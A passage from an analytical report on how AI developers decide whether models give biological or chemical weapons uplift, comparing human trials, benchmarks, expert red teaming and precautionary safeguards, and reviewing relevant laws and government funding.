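OpenAI's "High" threshold resembles CB-1, since it concerns meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Google DeepMind's first threshold covers attackers with low or moderate resources, and Amazon asks whether a model gives non-experts material uplift beyond public tools. Any of these definitions could be tested by comparing people with and without the model, but most decisions have rested on something else:

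| Developer and model | Date | Decision on biological or chemical danger | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Little added risk | Human trial |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Danger not ruled out | Precaution, after a human trial, red teaming and benchmarks |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as "High" | Precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | First threshold not reached | Question sets and expert assessment |
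| Amazon, unreleased model | July 2026 | No material uplift | Human trial |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1 treated as reached | Precaution, supported by benchmarks |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-2 not reached | Expert red teaming |

Only Meta and Amazon based a decision mainly on comparing people with and without access to a model, and Amazon did not say that it assigned participants at random. Meta had small teams plan fictional attacks, found no significant uplift from Llama 3 and judged the added risk low. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards for a "High" model.

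The entries for Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are from 2024 and 2025. All three companies have released stronger models since, so the table may not reflect how they decide now. It can also be hard to tell how much weight a developer gave to each kind of evidence. Gupta and colleagues note that no model report had met the criteria of the STREAM reporting standard.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

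Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1. It had already treated earlier models as having that level of ability, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable, so Anthropic kept the same protections. Once a developer has applied safeguards to one model as a precaution, it is sensible to apply them to every stronger model, and this requires no new trial.

Benchmark scores supported the same conclusion. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 58%, compared with 22.1% for experts. Small differences between models on that test mean little, because after Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Claude Mythos 5 went from three points behind Claude Opus 5 to four points ahead. Anthropic plans to retire another of its biology benchmarks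 because it doubts that a good score shows a design would work in reality.

For CB-2, the decision depended mostly on experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model still had too few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only a skilled user would catch.

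*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique from September 2026, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the decision relied on too few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three were chemists, one of whom thought the model useless, and another three could easily have given a different impression. The critique recommends more experts and an independent check of the evidence. It also recommends new automated tests, because expert judgment may be too slow for future models.

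Anthropic's other human test was a 16-hour exercise run with an outside partner, Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

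Everyone had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. It tested whether generalists using AI could match specialists using AI, which is close to the question in CB-2. However, five teams is a very small sample, and because no group worked unaided, nobody knows how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without AI. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. METR's first programming trial is a good reason to distrust such impressions, since the programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

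### Have developers cut back on trials?

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The comparison apparently covered only recent models, because OpenAI had published a trial of GPT-4 in early 2024 and Meta had published one of Llama 3 a few months later. Neither company seems to have explained publicly why it had no newer trial to show.

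Anthropic continued using trials for longer. Partly because of the trial for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Anthropic then listed a virology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, one on creative biology for Claude Opus 4.6. Another virology trial followed that spring for Claude Mythos Preview.

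Anthropic again lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but the only tests with people it describes are red teaming and the crop exercise, and it reports no results from a control arm. In the same document, Anthropic says it may skip trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. That reasoning makes sense for a small or minor model, but is less convincing for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic presents as its most capable model and an advance on the frontier, though the gains in biology were modest.

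A second reason, which may matter more, is that Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. *Section 2*, a digest of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 as also placing less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A trial still contributes to such an assessment, but no single result has to determine its conclusion.

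### What is a trial worth once safeguards are on?

A trial is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent all of that harm, but they would do 10 units of harm themselves by blocking legitimate research. The expected harm is 20 units without safeguards and 10 with them, so the developer turns them on without waiting for a trial. If a trial then finds a significant effect, the safeguards stay on, so only a null result could change the decision.

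Whether it should change the decision depends on the trial's statistical power. With a one-sided 5% significance level, a harmless model produces a null result 95% of the time:

| Power of the trial | Chance of danger after a null result | Expected harm without safeguards | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 12 units | Keep the safeguards |
| 80% | 5% | 5 units | Remove them |

The weaker trial has no value for this decision because the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result. After a null result from the stronger trial, removing the safeguards would save a net 5 units (their cost of 10 minus the 5 units of expected harm), but only if they still cost 10.

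Developers can make safeguards much less burdensome. Hindustan Times reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 originally blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. In September, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access. Neither change required evidence that the model was less dangerous. In the example, an 85% cut would reduce the burden from 10 units to 1.5, and then even the null result from the stronger trial would not justify removing the safeguards.

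Precaution therefore makes trials less useful for deciding whether to have safeguards and more useful for adjusting them. To help with adjustments, a trial needs three groups: one using only the internet, one using the model with safeguards, and one using the model without them. If their success rates were 10%, 12% and 30%, the unrestricted model would add 20 percentage points and the safeguards would remove 18 of them. Testing only the unrestricted model would not show whether the safeguards worked, and testing only the restricted one would not show how much success rates would rise if someone got around them. If the success rate with safeguards were 25% instead of 12%, the developer would have a strong reason to tighten them, and records of what participants asked the model could show where.

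Open-weight models are an exception, since users can remove the safeguards and a trial can still inform the decision to publish.

### Why build safeguards before a trial?

In his post for METR, Righetti distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when those safeguards have to work reliably. A company that starts too late may have to choose between delaying a release and relying on a hastily built filter.

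He also thinks that using the filters early improves them, because customers complain about false alarms and testers find weaknesses while the stakes are still low. The experience with Fable 5 supports this view, since Anthropic needed time after the launch to make its filters less disruptive. But biologists with harmless questions had to put up with the first version, which is a drawback of acting early.

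Developers that adopt safeguards as a precaution might stop running trials, because they have less to gain from an expensive trial and a finding that the model is very dangerous could embarrass them. Yet the safeguards might be weaker than the developer thinks, and how strong they need to be depends on how much uplift they have to prevent. Righetti recommends deciding in advance which results would make safeguards necessary. Companies could also state in advance which results would lead them to tighten or relax existing safeguards.

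### What the law requires

According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. None of these three main laws requires developers to run a trial with people.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring trials. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and lists human uplift studies as one example of a suitable method, along with benchmarks, red teaming and several others. Developers can therefore choose a cheaper method instead of a trial.

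SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarize the results of those assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws let developers choose their assessment methods.

Public reporting may still have some effect on trials. If a developer has to publish a summary of its evidence, outsiders can notice when an important question was decided by three chemists, as critics of the Mythos 5.1 decision did. But the laws don't penalize weak evidence beyond exposing the developer to such criticism, and a company could comply with them for years without running a trial.

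### What governments do themselves

RAND ran the randomized cyberattack trial for Britain's AISI, whose researchers also worked on the persuasion experiments with debaters and canvassers. AISI's chemical and biological team plans to greatly expand the range and complexity of its evaluations over the next year.

Money should not be the main obstacle. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That was then about $160 million, enough for roughly 85 trials as expensive as Active Site's. AISI could afford a regular series of trials, though it has much else to spend the money on, including tests of models working alone.

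The government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab on the same day. The lab's first task is to use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The announcement does not mention uplift trials, but the lab's broader mission includes understanding biological risks that AI makes possible, so it could run or fund trials later.

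The government is providing £100 million of the £300 million headline figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in the form of computing, credits for using their models, access and technical support. These contributions could supply the model arm of a trial, but they would not pay participants or rent a laboratory. They would also make the lab dependent on two companies whose products it might have to judge, although the Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent nonprofit. The government will spend a further £65 million on monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, bringing its own spending on the initiative to £165 million, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

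The American government's known work is smaller and relies more on experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests leading models, took part in red teaming of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic listed that work separately from its own virology trial. Los Alamos, a government laboratory, ran the ten-person pilot with o1. Neither is a regular program of trials, and the government does not appear to have announced one.

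### Has evaluation shifted from benchmarks to trials?

Trials supplement benchmarks and remain rare. Paskov and colleagues say that human uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about frontier AI, and there are certainly more of these studies than in 2023. But of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, only seven were about the worst harm an attacker could do with a model. The others included work on subjects such as medicine and software engineering. Companies may also run trials that outsiders don't know about. Only one industry expert agreed to talk to the researchers, who think the reason was confidentiality rather than lack of interest.

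Developers can no longer rule out danger by showing that a model scores below experts on benchmarks, and they now mostly rely on precaution instead. They assume that a leading model could help novices with known weapons, and they add safeguards. They also ask experts whether the model has reached the next level, and they still use benchmarks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported five kinds of automated biology test. One compared the model with 57 people working on the same design problem without it, but that comparison does not measure uplift.

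Trials have influenced decisions in a few cases. The Claude Opus 4 trial contributed to Anthropic's choice of stronger safeguards, and Amazon changed its model after finding uplift in the radiological domain. Meta's Llama 3 trial is the clearest example in the table of a developer using a null result to support a release, but the study was too limited to rule out a moderate effect with much confidence.

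A trial could be more useful than either a benchmark or precaution for assessing manipulation. In Anthropic's test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated and its targets were simulated people. The persuasion experiments showed that a trial with real people would be fairly easy to run.
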